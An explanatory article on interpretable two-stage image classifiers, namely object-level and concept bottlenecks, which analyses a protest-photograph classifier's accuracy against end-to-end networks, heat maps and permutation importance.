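# Object-level and concept bottlenecks in interpretable image classification

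## How an image classifier can decide from named objects or concepts

Image classification is the task of giving a picture a label, such as "protest" or "no protest", a species of bird, or a grade of arthritis on a knee X-ray. Since the early 2010s, the usual tool has been a deep neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that are tuned on labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels. The network's internal layers have no names, and a person can't tell from the tuned numbers why one photograph was labelled a protest and another was not. A network that goes from pixels to the final label with no named stage in between is called an end-to-end model.

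Some classifiers first turn the picture into named features, such as flags and people or wing colours and beak shapes, and then predict the label from those features only. Part of the appeal is that named features give people units they can inspect. *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of protest photographs, compares photographs with text. A researcher who sorts articles by computer can list the words that mark a topic and check whether they make sense, but a photograph has no ready-made units like words.

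A two-stage classifier computes f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the image, h turns it into named features, and g turns those features into a label. This notation follows *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead writes f(g(x)), where g produces the features and f produces the label. The second stage never receives x, so it cannot use any information that the first stage drops.

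That condition rules out some similar-looking systems, such as a network that produces the label and a list of concepts as separate outputs from the same internal layers. Koh and colleagues point out that changing the concept list in such a network doesn't change the label, because the label doesn't depend on the list. In a true two-stage classifier, a radiologist can delete "bone spur" from the list and see whether the predicted arthritis grade falls.

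Researchers were already building classifiers that decide from named concepts in 2009, for faces and animals. End-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy, which gave researchers the impression that using human-readable features makes a classifier less accurate.

### Objects, masks and concept scores

The first stage can take two main forms. One is an object-level bottleneck, which uses standard computer vision to output a list of detected, labelled objects. An object detector draws rectangles, called bounding boxes, around candidate objects and names each one. Instance segmentation also marks the pixels that belong to each object. A program can use these marked pixels, called a mask, to measure how much of the image the object fills.

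For each candidate, the detector computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every name it knows. It usually keeps the highest-scoring name and discards candidates whose score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more small or half-hidden objects but also admits more false detections. Detectors also tend to propose the same object several times, so a filter measures how much the boxes overlap and keeps only the most confident box in each cluster.

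The detector's training data determine its vocabulary, the set of names it can give to objects. Of the datasets that Scholz and colleagues describe, PASCAL VOC has 20 object names, COCO has 80 and LVIS has 1,203. If an object's name is not in the vocabulary, the detector either omits the object from its list or lists it under the name of something that resembles it.

Pictures contain different numbers of objects, but most second stages need an input of fixed length. The input therefore usually has one slot per name, which holds a yes or no, a count, or an area. With the LVIS vocabulary and counts, a street scene with twelve people, two flags and one car becomes a row of 1,203 numbers containing a 12, a 2, a 1 and 1,200 zeros.

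A concept bottleneck outputs a score for each of a set of named concepts, which need not be objects, such as "black wings", "medium-sized" or "narrow joint space". The training labels for these scores come from people who annotate pictures by hand or, in many newer systems, from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and their captions that can rate how well a phrase fits a picture. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* combines the object and concept forms in a system that first finds objects and then scores concepts on each one. A reader can check "flag: 2" by looking for a flag inside each of the two masks, but can't check a score of 0.7 for "medium-sized" this way when it is computed from the whole picture.

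### What a heat map shows

The main alternative to object and concept bottlenecks is to leave the end-to-end model unchanged and explain its decisions afterwards with a heat map, which marks the pixels credited with a decision. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for this. The layers near the network's output produce coarse grids, each of which records where in the picture a learned pattern occurred. Grad-CAM computes how much a change in each grid would affect the score for a label such as "protest", weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and overlays the sum on the photograph in colour.

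A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), presents such maps as a way to show where in the image a prediction comes from, and demonstrates them on a small network that tells cats from cars with 86.5% accuracy. Sometimes the location is enough to reveal a problem without a list of objects, as when the map highlights a photographer's watermark in the corner.

More often, the map marks the region that bears on the score but doesn't show what the network computes there. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Scholz and colleagues found the same problem with a photograph of a protest, where the highlighted area covers a group of people and could refer to the people, their clothes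 or the flags among them. They also ran four methods on the same photograph and got different maps. One highlighted a flag, the foliage of a tree and two patches that the researchers could not interpret.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an online user study of saliency maps, reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The heat maps helped participants notice some features that the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

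An object-level bottleneck lists the objects in an image, which a heat map does not do, and with masks it also shows where they are. It does not yet show which of the listed objects determined the classification.

### Three claims inside one word

Advocates of two-stage classifiers usually call them interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that the word covers several distinct ideas and that researchers seldom say which one they mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) repeats the complaint. For classifiers of the form g(h(x)), three claims need to be separated.

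One requirement is that the features have readable names. Lipton calls the general property decomposability, which means that each input and parameter has a meaning someone can put into words. Without it, even a simple rule doesn't explain a decision. For example, a decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, but people can't make sense of one that tests whether pixel 4,017 is darker than some value. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) formalizes this point to explain why people regard trees and additive models over raw pixels as uninterpretable.

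Readable inputs do not guarantee that a person can follow the second stage. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through the calculation in reasonable time. A second stage that adds up the votes of a thousand decision trees over object counts fails this test, even though every count has a plain name. Lipton adds that a deep tree or a very long linear formula can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so the type of model is not enough to tell whether a person can follow it.

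*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that either property can occur without the other. If the second stage is a short weighted sum but one of its inputs is an unnamed number that already encodes the answer, the arithmetic is transparent but worthless as an explanation. If the unnamed number carries no information and a large neural network processes the named concepts, every input to the decision has a name, but nobody can say how the network combines them.

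The remaining claim is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. In their worst case, a judge receives a risk prediction and a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction. They conclude that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because people can only rate how plausible they find an explanation.

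Rudin holds that inherently interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. In a two-stage classifier, Rudin is right about g, which receives only the output of h, so an explanation of g in terms of its inputs can be exact. The names given to those inputs still need checking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a paper on text models, calls an explanation causally faithful if the variable it cites did drive the output, and semantically faithful if the variable's name describes what the variable encodes. A score labelled "black wings" might have driven the decision and yet respond to dark forest behind the bird.

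*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which concept bottlenecks still gave values for a concept after the experimenters had masked the part of the image that contained it.

### What a list of names throws away

A detector might return the same list for a photograph of a political march and a photograph of football supporters on their way to a stadium: forty people, six flags, three banners. The slogans and colours differ, but the vocabulary has no entries for slogans or team colours. The second stage, g, therefore receives identical inputs and must give both photographs the same label, so one label will be wrong however much g is improved.

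Suppose 100 photographs share one list, and 60 of them show protests. If g answers "protest" for that list, it is right 60 times. If it answers "no protest", it is right 40 times, and if it flips a coin, it is right about 50 times. The best possible accuracy on these photographs is therefore 60%, even if a person or an end-to-end model could sort all 100 correctly from the pixels. If they are part of a collection of 1,000 in which every other list belongs to a single label, the best possible accuracy for the whole collection is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 100% = 96%. In general, the best possible accuracy is the sum, over all lists, of the fraction of photographs with that list times the share of those photographs that have its most frequent label.

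Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for a bottleneck that loses no information about the label: I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. This conditional mutual information measures how much information the image X adds about the label Y once the concepts C are known. For the 100 photographs, it is 0.97 bits out of a possible 1 if the pixels determine the label, so the shared list leaves almost all of the uncertainty about the label unresolved. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets usually fall short of the condition because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised the same concern about reducing an image to a small set of concepts that experts chose beforehand.

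A larger vocabulary raises the accuracy ceiling only where the new names separate images that had the same description but different labels. Converting the list of objects to a fixed-length row can lower the ceiling again. Counts keep the number of people and flags but lose who holds which flag, and a row that records only the highest score for each concept loses the number as well. If scores have many decimal places, hardly any two photographs share exactly the same row, so the ceiling seems to disappear. However, a second stage that benefits from the fourth decimal of the "flag" score may be using information unrelated to flags. This is called leakage, where a score carries information about the label beyond the concept it is named after.

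Some designers openly accept a loss of readability and add a side channel, an unnamed set of numbers that runs directly from the image to the second stage. Debot and Marra report that this often closes the accuracy gap, but that predictions can then depend entirely on the side channel instead of the named objects or concepts.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is rare. In the collection of Scholz and colleagues, about 11% of the photographs show a protest, so a program that always answered "no protest" would be right 89% of the time but find no protests. Precision is the share of "protest" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual protests that the classifier finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low if either of them is low. The rule with the best accuracy can have the worst F1 score. If the invented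 numbers are reversed, so that 40 of the 100 photographs with one list are protests, answering "no protest" to all of them gives the best accuracy, 60%, but an F1 score of zero. Answering "protest" to all of them gives 40% accuracy, a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.57.

### Why the detour can still pay

The ceiling is what is possible with unlimited training data, but real projects have a limited number of labelled images. A second stage that receives a few meaningful numbers has far less to learn than an end-to-end model, which has to learn from the labels alone which of many thousands of pixel patterns matter.

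Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the image and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Let d be the number of image inputs, k the number of concepts, v the variance of the noise in the labels and w the variance of the noise in the concepts. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's excess error (the error above the unavoidable minimum) is at most (kv/d + w) / (v + w) times that of a standard model. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, v = 9 and w = 1, the factor is 0.11. Swapping the two noise levels raises the factor to 0.90, which is hardly an advantage. The bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and they are much less noisy than the labels. The derivation assumes that the label depends on the image only through the concepts, so it does not cover the football crowd example.

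On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model matched the standard model with about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so the set is unusually complete. Debot and Marra call a performance gap inevitable when the concepts do not capture everything the task needs, and the X-ray result is compatible with that claim.

The other source of advantage is pretraining on outside data. A detector can already be trained on a large collection of annotated everyday photographs, so that the project's own labels only have to fit g. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* keeps both the object finder and the concept scorer fixed and trains only the final linear layer. An end-to-end model can also start from a network trained on other pictures, so the benefit depends on the pretraining behind each model. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy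 and interpretability a myth. Her evidence is strongest for tables of data whose columns already have a clear meaning, and she grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that concept bottlenecks built without hand-made annotations still tend to perform worse than opaque networks.

Whether a particular two-stage classifier is worth using therefore depends on measurement, and the evidence addresses three questions. The first is how much accuracy or F1 score it loses or gains against an end-to-end model trained on the same images. The second is whether the names identify the visual cue, the property of the image that changes the decision. One common test measures permutation importance, which is how far the classifier's score drops when the values of a single feature are shuffled across images, but a large drop for "person" doesn't show whether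 the cue is a face, a crowd or a raised arm. The third is how the names can mislead. A detector can be wrong, a concept score can leak information beyond the concept it names, or the model can fall into a reasoning shortcut, in which it predicts the right labels from concepts it has identified wrongly.

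## Protest photographs: how the classifier was built and how accurate it is

Scholz and colleagues built an object-level bottleneck for political scientists who search social media for photographs of protests. Their study, published in *Political Analysis*, compares 32 versions of a two-stage classifier with end-to-end networks on the same photographs. The comparison shows how much accuracy the classifier loses by working from a list of objects, and how much more it loses when its second stage is one a person can follow.

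### Collecting and labelling the photographs

The photographs come from Twitter posts with a location. The researchers used ACLED, a database of protests and armed conflict, to choose 14 countries that differed in region and type of government. For each country, they picked a period that covered the rise and fall of a wave of protest, such as October to December 2019 in Chile. These periods contained 135 million tweets with 16 million images, from which the researchers drew at most 100,000 images per country.

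*Online Appendix for Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a protest image as a photograph that shows all or part of a publicly visible event at which at least one person makes a political statement. A banner with no protesters near it does not count. Four coders labelled photographs "protest" or "no protest" and rated their certainty in each label as high or low.

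In the first round, the coders received 6,000 random photographs from each country. To choose the photographs for three further rounds of 3,000, the researchers trained a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches to combine. The transformer gave each unlabelled photograph a protest score between 0 and 1, and the researchers drew equal numbers of photographs from 20 bands of that score. This produced a larger share of protest images than a random sample would contain. Protests are rarer in an ordinary stream of tweets, so any of the classifiers would probably produce more false alarms there for each protest it found.

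The researchers dropped four countries that had fewer than 100 protest photographs each. This left 141,538 photographs, of which 15,567 (11%) show a protest. The share ranges from 1.9% in South Africa to 27% in Chile. The researchers used 80% of the photographs for training and kept 28,308, including 3,113 protest photographs, for testing. Before labelling, they had removed near-duplicates, because a copy of a training photograph in the test set would make a classifier look better than it is.

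Two coders independently labeled each of 65,120 photographs. Their agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for protest against no protest and 0.68 for the four separate answers. Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both coders call 11% of the photographs protests, a kappa of 0.81 means that they agree on about 96% of all the photographs. One coder's labels would then have an F1 score of about 0.83 when scored against the other's, which is a rough yardstick for the classifiers.

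### From a photograph to a row of numbers

The first stage uses two instance segmenters that other research groups had already trained. One recognises the 80 object categories in COCO and the other the 1,203 in LVIS. Scholz and colleagues left both unchanged, so the first stage was never trained on protest labels. This prevents one common kind of leakage, in which a category such as "flag" comes to include other things that help to predict protests.

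The LVIS segmenter makes many errors even on its own benchmark. Its mask average precision, which measures how accurately it names and outlines objects, is 0.25 out of 1. The COCO segmenter scores 0.52, but its task is easier because it has far fewer names to choose from. The researchers chose this version of the LVIS segmenter partly by inspecting its output. Another version scored higher on the benchmark, but this one recognized frequent objects more reliably. They discarded detections with a confidence score below 0.1, a permissive threshold.

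They then turned each list of objects into a row of numbers in four ways. A binary row records whether an object is present, and a count row records how many times it appears. The other two use the masks to record the area of the largest object with a given name, or the summed area of all objects with that name, as a share of the image. Scholz and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a candlelight vigil. These are five of the entries:

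| Row | Poster | Person | Flag | Candle | Gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count | 5 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest area | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Summed area | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The candles make the scene recognizable as a vigil, but they cover so little of the image that both of their areas round to zero. The people cover 28% of the image, while the largest of them covers only 3%, which suggests a crowd rather than a portrait. None of the rows shows who is holding the posters. Scholz and colleagues considered adding relations, such as the distance between two kinds of object, but this would greatly increase the number of features, because 1,203 names form 723,003 possible pairs.

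For the second stage, the researchers tried four standard methods:

- Logistic regression gives each name a weight, adds up the weighted entries and converts the sum into a probability.
- A single decision tree applies one chain of tests, such as whether people cover more than a tenth of the image.
- A random forest combines the answers of many trees that it trains separately on random parts of the data.
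- Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave.

### Accuracy with and without the named stage

The table shows F1 scores on the test photographs for all 32 combinations of two vocabularies, four kinds of row and four methods. Each cell gives the COCO score first and the LVIS score second.

| Row | Logistic regression | Single tree | Random forest | Boosted trees |
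|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.407 / 0.651 | 0.381 / 0.567 | 0.323 / 0.518 | 0.465 / 0.690 |
| Count | 0.551 / 0.594 | 0.602 / 0.604 | 0.567 / 0.568 | 0.622 / 0.718 |
| Largest area | 0.005 / 0.080 | 0.452 / 0.562 | 0.374 / 0.508 | 0.516 / 0.713 |
| Summed area | 0.012 / 0.187 | 0.460 / 0.584 | 0.385 / 0.523 | 0.518 / 0.720 |

The larger vocabulary, LVIS, scores higher in every cell, although its segmenter is less accurate. COCO has no name for a flag, banner or poster, so a classifier that uses it has to rely heavily on the people in the photograph. Counts help COCO most, presumably because they distinguish a crowd from a lone figure. When counts are included, the 1,123 additional LVIS names raise the F1 score of a single tree by only 0.002 but that of boosted trees by almost 0.10, because thousands of trees can use many objects that each carry a little information.

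Logistic regression nearly fails when the inputs are areas, probably because the numbers are so small. A candle that covers a thousandth of the image needs a weight 1,000 times larger than in the binary row to have the same effect, and the standard settings penalize large weights. Trees don't have this problem because they only compare each number with a threshold.

The best two-stage classifier uses LVIS names, summed areas and boosted trees, and has an F1 score of 0.7203. For comparison, Scholz and colleagues trained two end-to-end models on the same photographs. ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network that builds up patterns from small neighbourhoods of pixels, scores 0.7489. A vision transformer scores 0.8226, about as high as one human coder would score against another under the assumption above.

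Both end-to-end networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images, and then fine-tuned in full on the protest photographs. The segmenters were also trained on other images, but were never fine-tuned on the protest photographs. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of using a segmenter and leaving it fixed. A newer segmenter or end-to-end network could also change the accuracy gap.

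An F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. I calculated the counts in the following table by applying the precision and recall that Scholz and colleagues report to the 3,113 protest images in the test set. The table also includes two simpler second stages.

| Classifier | F1 | Protests found | Protests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
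| LVIS counts, single tree | 0.6044 | 1,764 | 1,349 | 960 |
| LVIS binary, logistic regression | 0.6510 | 1,811 | 1,302 | 640 |
| LVIS summed area, boosted trees | 0.7203 | 2,078 | 1,035 | 579 |
| ResNet50 | 0.7489 | 2,281 | 832 | 698 |
| Vision transformer | 0.8226 | 2,509 | 604 | 478 |

Scholz and colleagues call the scores of their best two-stage classifier and ResNet50 "almost identical". *Transparent Two-level Classification Method for Images*, a page from the Center for Image Analysis in the Social Sciences, describes the accuracy as roughly on par with popular networks of this type. Both descriptions are fair for total errors, of which the two-stage classifier makes 1,614 and ResNet50 makes 1,530. But the two-stage classifier misses 203 more protests than ResNet50 and raises 119 fewer false alarms. Compared with the transformer, it misses more protests, raises more false alarms and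 makes about 50% more errors in total, which is a larger gap than the "slightly lower" performance described in the study's conclusion.

Doubtful labels don't explain the gap between the best two-stage classifier and the transformer. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the photographs that coders had labelled with high certainty, all three models improved, but the transformer improved most. It reached 0.8781, compared with 0.7919 for ResNet50 and 0.7596 for the best two-stage classifier. The gap grew from 0.10 to 0.12.

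The training scores suggest that the two-stage classifiers lose some of their accuracy to overfitting. The best one labels every training photograph correctly, but its F1 score falls from 1.00 in training to 0.72 on new photographs. The transformer's falls from 0.91 to 0.82. The trees learn combinations of objects that fit the training photographs but often don't apply to others. Identical object lists can't account for most of the loss in this collection. Boosted trees reach 0.98 in training even with binary rows, so few protest images have exactly the same list as an image without a protest. Such matches would become more common in a much larger collection.

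A third network in the comparison shows how much the training data matter. It has the same ResNet50 design, but an earlier group trained it on about 40,000 other images, and it scores only 0.5116 on the new test set. Comparing the two-stage classifier with this network alone would make it seem that naming objects improves accuracy by a wide margin.

The two-stage classifier has the shortest reported run times, but they seem to leave out its first stage. Scholz and colleagues report at most 12 minutes to train a second stage, against 15 hours for ResNet50 and 30 hours for the transformer. Classifying one image takes 0.0007 seconds with boosted trees, 0.0025 with ResNet50 and 0.0129 with the transformer. A segmenter has to run its own large network on the pixels and then draw a mask for each object, so it's hard to see how it could finish in less than a third of the time ResNet50 takes to produce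 one label. The 0.0007 seconds almost certainly cover only the step that turns the finished row of numbers into a label. That figure is useful to someone who already has the object lists and wants to train several classifiers on them, but it does not show that the whole pipeline is faster.

### The price of a readable second stage

Boosted trees, the second stage with the best F1 score, are also the hardest to follow. During tuning, their score kept improving up to 10,000 trees, each up to eight tests deep. At that size, a single photograph can pass through 80,000 yes-or-no tests before the program adds up the results. Although each test refers to a plain name such as "flag" or "person", the classifier is far from simulatable in Lipton's sense.

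Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that adding trees makes the classifier harder to interpret, and they measure permutation importance on the finished model. The second stage therefore has to be explained after training, much as an end-to-end network does, but it can be explained in terms of named objects rather than the pixels of a heat map.

Logistic regression on binary rows is the most accurate version that a person could check by hand. The score for a photograph is a fixed starting value plus the weights of the objects present. For the vigil, a reader would add the weights for poster, person, flag, candle and any other objects the segmenter found. Interpreting all 1,203 weights is harder, partly because the model can split weight arbitrarily between objects that often occur together, such as people and jackets.

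This version has an F1 score of 0.6510. It misses 267 more protests than the boosted trees and raises 61 more false alarms. Its F1 score is 0.17 below the transformer's, compared with a gap of 0.10 for the best two-stage classifier. On the high-certainty photographs it scores 0.6861, which is 0.19 below the transformer.

A single tree can be easier to follow, since the researchers allowed at most 16 tests in a row, but it scores lower. The best one scores 0.6044. The tree that uses COCO counts scores almost as well, at 0.6023, and only slightly higher on its training photographs (0.6092), as expected of a small tree that has not memorized them. It finds 72% of the protests, more than the best boosted classifier, but nearly half of the photographs it labels as protests are not. A researcher who plans to check every labeled photograph by hand might accept that, but it would be a serious drawback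 for someone who wants to count protests automatically.

### Photographs of fire, smoke and police

To find out which protests the classifier misses, Scholz and colleagues sorted the photographs into 30 groups by visual similarity. Their trained transformer represents each photograph internally as a row of 768 numbers, and they used a standard clustering method to group similar rows. They then looked at a sample of images from each group and gave the group a name. The table shows how the best two-stage classifier did on six groups from the test set.

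| Group | Protests found | Protests missed | Other images | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest with flags | 714 | 58 | 52 | 38 | 0.9370 |
| Protest with signboards | 450 | 174 | 152 | 32 | 0.8137 |
| Large mass protests | 365 | 167 | 185 | 77 | 0.7495 |
| Gatherings | 210 | 137 | 532 | 118 | 0.6222 |
| State police | 59 | 74 | 322 | 34 | 0.5221 |
| Fire and smoke | 64 | 101 | 267 | 25 | 0.5039 |

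Precision is higher than recall in most groups, which means that the classifier misses protests more often than it mistakes other images for protests. Scholz and colleagues mistakenly conclude the opposite in the appendix, but the counts confirm that missed protests are more common. In the fire and smoke group, the classifier misses 101 protests and raises 25 false alarms. The one clear exception among the larger groups is "African gatherings", with 19 missed protests and 26 false alarms.

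According to Scholz and colleagues, LVIS has no names for fire, smoke or police officers, so a photograph of police facing a burning barricade might reach the second stage as a few people and some clothing. The classifier misses 61% of the protests in the fire and smoke group and 56% of those in the police group, against 8% in the flag group. These figures suggest that it systematically misses certain kinds of protest, although Scholz and colleagues conclude that it does not. This matters for anyone who studies violence at protests, because confrontations would drop out of the data more often than peaceful marches.

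The F1 scores exaggerate the contrast between the groups because the groups contain different shares of protests. In the flag group, 772 of 824 images show a protest, so a program that labeled every image a protest would score 0.97, higher than the classifier's 0.94. The classifier behaves almost like that program, wrongly labeling 38 of the 52 flag images without a protest as protests. In the fire and smoke group, only 38% of the images show a protest, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. Recall does not depend on the share of protests, and it still differs greatly between the groups.

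It is also uncertain how much of the difference comes from the missing names, because nobody scored the transformer on these groups. Fire and police photographs might be hard for end-to-end models too. For example, smoke can hide people and signs, and a burning street looks much the same after a riot as after an accident.

The missing names explain only part of the gap, even if they caused every error in these two groups. The two groups contain 175 of the 1,035 missed protests. If the classifier had found all 175 and raised no false alarms in either group, its overall F1 score would have risen from 0.72 to about 0.77, ahead of ResNet50 but still well behind the transformer. Signboard protests, mass protests and gatherings account for another 478 missed protests, even though LVIS has names for the people and signs in them. Those misses must have other causes, such as objects that the segmenter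 misses, the words on a sign, or the way people stand and face one another.

Scholz and colleagues suggest that the number of people is a poor guide to whether a gathering is a protest. The classifier handles some crowds well. It correctly rejects 406 of 413 non-protest images in a group of football photographs and 450 of 460 in a group of concert photographs. But it also misses seven of the eight protest images in the concert group, so part of this success comes from rarely labelling such scenes as protests.

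The two-stage classifier scores highest in Algeria (0.82, against 0.91 for the transformer) and lowest in Bahrain (0.43, against 0.67). Both models tend to score low in countries with few protest images, partly because a few false alarms lower the score more when there are few real protests. The test set has 56 protest images for Bahrain. The two-stage classifier finds 27 of them and raises 44 false alarms, while the transformer finds 38 and raises 19.

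Russia has nearly as large a gap, with scores of 0.53 and 0.76. In Lebanon and South Africa the gap is about 0.06, and in South Africa the two models detect 29 and 30 of 53 protests. These counts are too small to rank individual countries reliably, but the transformer scores higher in all ten. A researcher comparing how often protests appear in photographs from Russia and Algeria would therefore need a separate correction for each country.

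### Detectors with a free vocabulary

The missing names could be added by using a newer detector with an open vocabulary, which tries to find whatever objects a user names, without further training. Scholz and colleagues mention this as a possible extension, and their online demonstration lets users list their own objects. They warn that a vocabulary made for one topic would be less useful for others.

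In *Perceive, Refine, Reason*, Qi and Ling (2026) tested four open-vocabulary detectors on photographs that members of the US Congress had posted on Facebook. Two people had drawn boxes and masks around 220 objects in 105 of these images and labeled them with nine names, including "U.S. flag", "tie" and "organization symbol". Before any checking, the best detector found 50% of the objects, and 37% of its detections were correct.

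Qi and Ling then added a second check, in which a multimodal language model accepted, rejected or renamed each detected object. In one case it rejected a "U.S. flag" because the flag was the Dominican Republic's. With this check and more exact masks, the same detector's precision rose to 80%, but its recall fell to 33%. The check covers only objects that the detector has proposed, so it can't recover any that the detector missed.

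Recall differed sharply between names. After the check, the detector found 85% of the US flags, 57% of the podiums and 41% of the suits. None of the four detectors found more than a few of the symbols of organizations or politicians. Recall for "military" was also below 10%, which suggests it would be low for "police officer" too, since both names depend on recognizing a uniform. Fire looks more distinctive and might be easier to detect, but Qi and Ling did not test it. The figures for individual names are rough because there were only 105 images.

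They also propose correcting counts for known errors. If a detector reports D objects with precision P and recall R, the estimated true number is D × P / R. Multiplying by P removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by R adds the expected misses. The correction assumes the error rates are the same in the new data as in the test sample.

That assumption fails for the protest classifier. Dividing its overall precision by its overall recall gives a correction factor of 0.7821 / 0.6675, or about 1.17. In the fire and smoke group, the classifier labels 89 images as protests, so the corrected estimate is 104, but the true number is 165. In the flag group, it labels 752 images as protests, so the corrected estimate is 881, but the true number is 772. A correction that works for the whole collection would therefore still underestimate the number of protest images in the fire and smoke group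 and overestimate it in the flag group.

Another option is to have a general-purpose model label the images. In *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, a study of Taiwan's 2024 Bluebird protests, Weener and Chang (2026) gave 21,572 images from the social network Threads to GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images. It answered a long list of questions about people, animals, signs, flags and political parties. Boosted trees then used 93 of these visual features to predict how many likes a post received. This two-stage design needs no fixed detector vocabulary, but the study did not use it to classify whether an image shows a protest.

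Using the same design to detect protests would require leaving out some of the features that GPT-4o scored, because one of them was whether the image shows a protest. If the second stage received that score, it could simply copy it, and the classifier would again go from pixels to "protest" without a usable reason. A designer would have to keep only the features that describe visible parts of the scene.

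Hand-made labels already exist for some of the missing names. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes the older collection used to train the ready-made ResNet50 as containing 40,764 images, including 11,659 of protests, with labels for ten visual attributes. The features it discusses include fire, police and protest signs. Researchers could use those labels to train a concept bottleneck that scores "fire" and "police" directly, without drawing a mask around either.

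## Protest photographs: what object importance shows about visual cues

The two-stage protest classifier gives up some accuracy but should let researchers see which objects make it label a photograph "protest". Scholz and colleagues support this claim by comparing heat maps, measuring how much each object matters to the classifier, and asking a human coder which objects she would rely on. People are by far the classifier's most important input. It is much less clear from the results which property of the people matters, or how much the flags and signs contribute.

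### Four heat maps of one protest

Scholz and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and three other heat-map methods to a single protest photograph:

- Deconvolution starts from a pattern that the network has learned and traces it back to the pixels that set it off.
- Integrated gradients compares the photograph with a baseline, usually a black square, and adds up each pixel's effect on the score on the way from black to the full picture.
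- Attention rollout combines a vision transformer's attention weights, which set how much each patch of the image draws on the others.

The Grad-CAM map highlights a group of people, whereas the attention map marks a flag and a few other small areas. Scholz and colleagues treat this contrast as a disagreement between methods, but they made the attention map from the transformer and the other three maps from ResNet50. ResNet50 may have relied on the crowd and the transformer on the flag, so both maps could be right. Attention rollout also does not depend on the label, so it would produce the same map for "no protest" as for "protest". A stricter test would run several methods on the same network and on many photographs.

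The lack of object names is the stronger objection to heat maps, because it would remain even if all four maps agreed. An object list supplies the names, but researchers still have to measure how much each object affects the decision.

### Shuffling one object at a time

The simplest way to look for protest objects is to compare photographs with and without a protest. People cover 34% of the average protest image and 22% of the average non-protest image. Posters are common in protest images, but they cover a larger area in non-protest images. Scholz and colleagues suggest this may be because some non-protest images are close-ups of a poster.

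These averages describe the photographs, and the classifier may use the objects differently. To find out what the classifier depends on, the researchers measured permutation importance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the finished classifier on a set of labelled photographs and compute its F1 score.
2. Take the column of values for one object, such as the share of each image that people cover, and redistribute those values at random among the photographs. Leave every other column alone.
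3. Run the same classifier on the altered rows, without retraining it, and compute the F1 score again.
4. Subtract the new score from the old one. The difference is the object's importance.
5. Restore the column and repeat the procedure with the next object.

In the photograph of the candlelight vigil, for example, people cover 28% of the image. The shuffle might replace that value with the 2% from a photograph of a nearly empty street, while the values for the vigil's posters, flag and candles stay the same. If the classifier still labels most photographs correctly, it doesn't need the true values for people.

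Scholz and colleagues did this for their best two-stage classifier. They calculated the importance separately for each country and averaged the results so that Chile, with 3,792 protest photographs, would not count far more than Bahrain, with 283. The F1 score fell by 0.19 for "person", 0.03 for "flag", 0.02 for "signboard" and 0.01 for "banner".

The researchers used the training photographs, which the classifier labels perfectly, so each drop starts from an F1 score of 1.00. If the shuffle caused equal numbers of missed protests and false alarms, a drop of 0.19 would mean 19 of each for every 100 protest photographs. The drop for banners would mean one missed protest and one false alarm per 100.

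The high importance of "person" does not show that the classifier recognises crowds. The classifier's only direct information about people is the total area they cover, so a portrait that fills 28% of an image has the same "person" entry as the 19 people at the vigil. The trees might distinguish the two images indirectly, for instance by the number of other objects in the scene, but the importance of "person" doesn't measure this.

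The measure also gives rare objects low values. Suppose candles appeared in 2% of photographs. A shuffle would change whether a candle is present in only about 4% of the rows, because roughly 2% would lose one and 2% would gain one. Even if a candle determined the classification wherever it appeared, its average importance would be small. People are among the three most frequent objects in all ten countries, so shuffling their areas alters far more rows.

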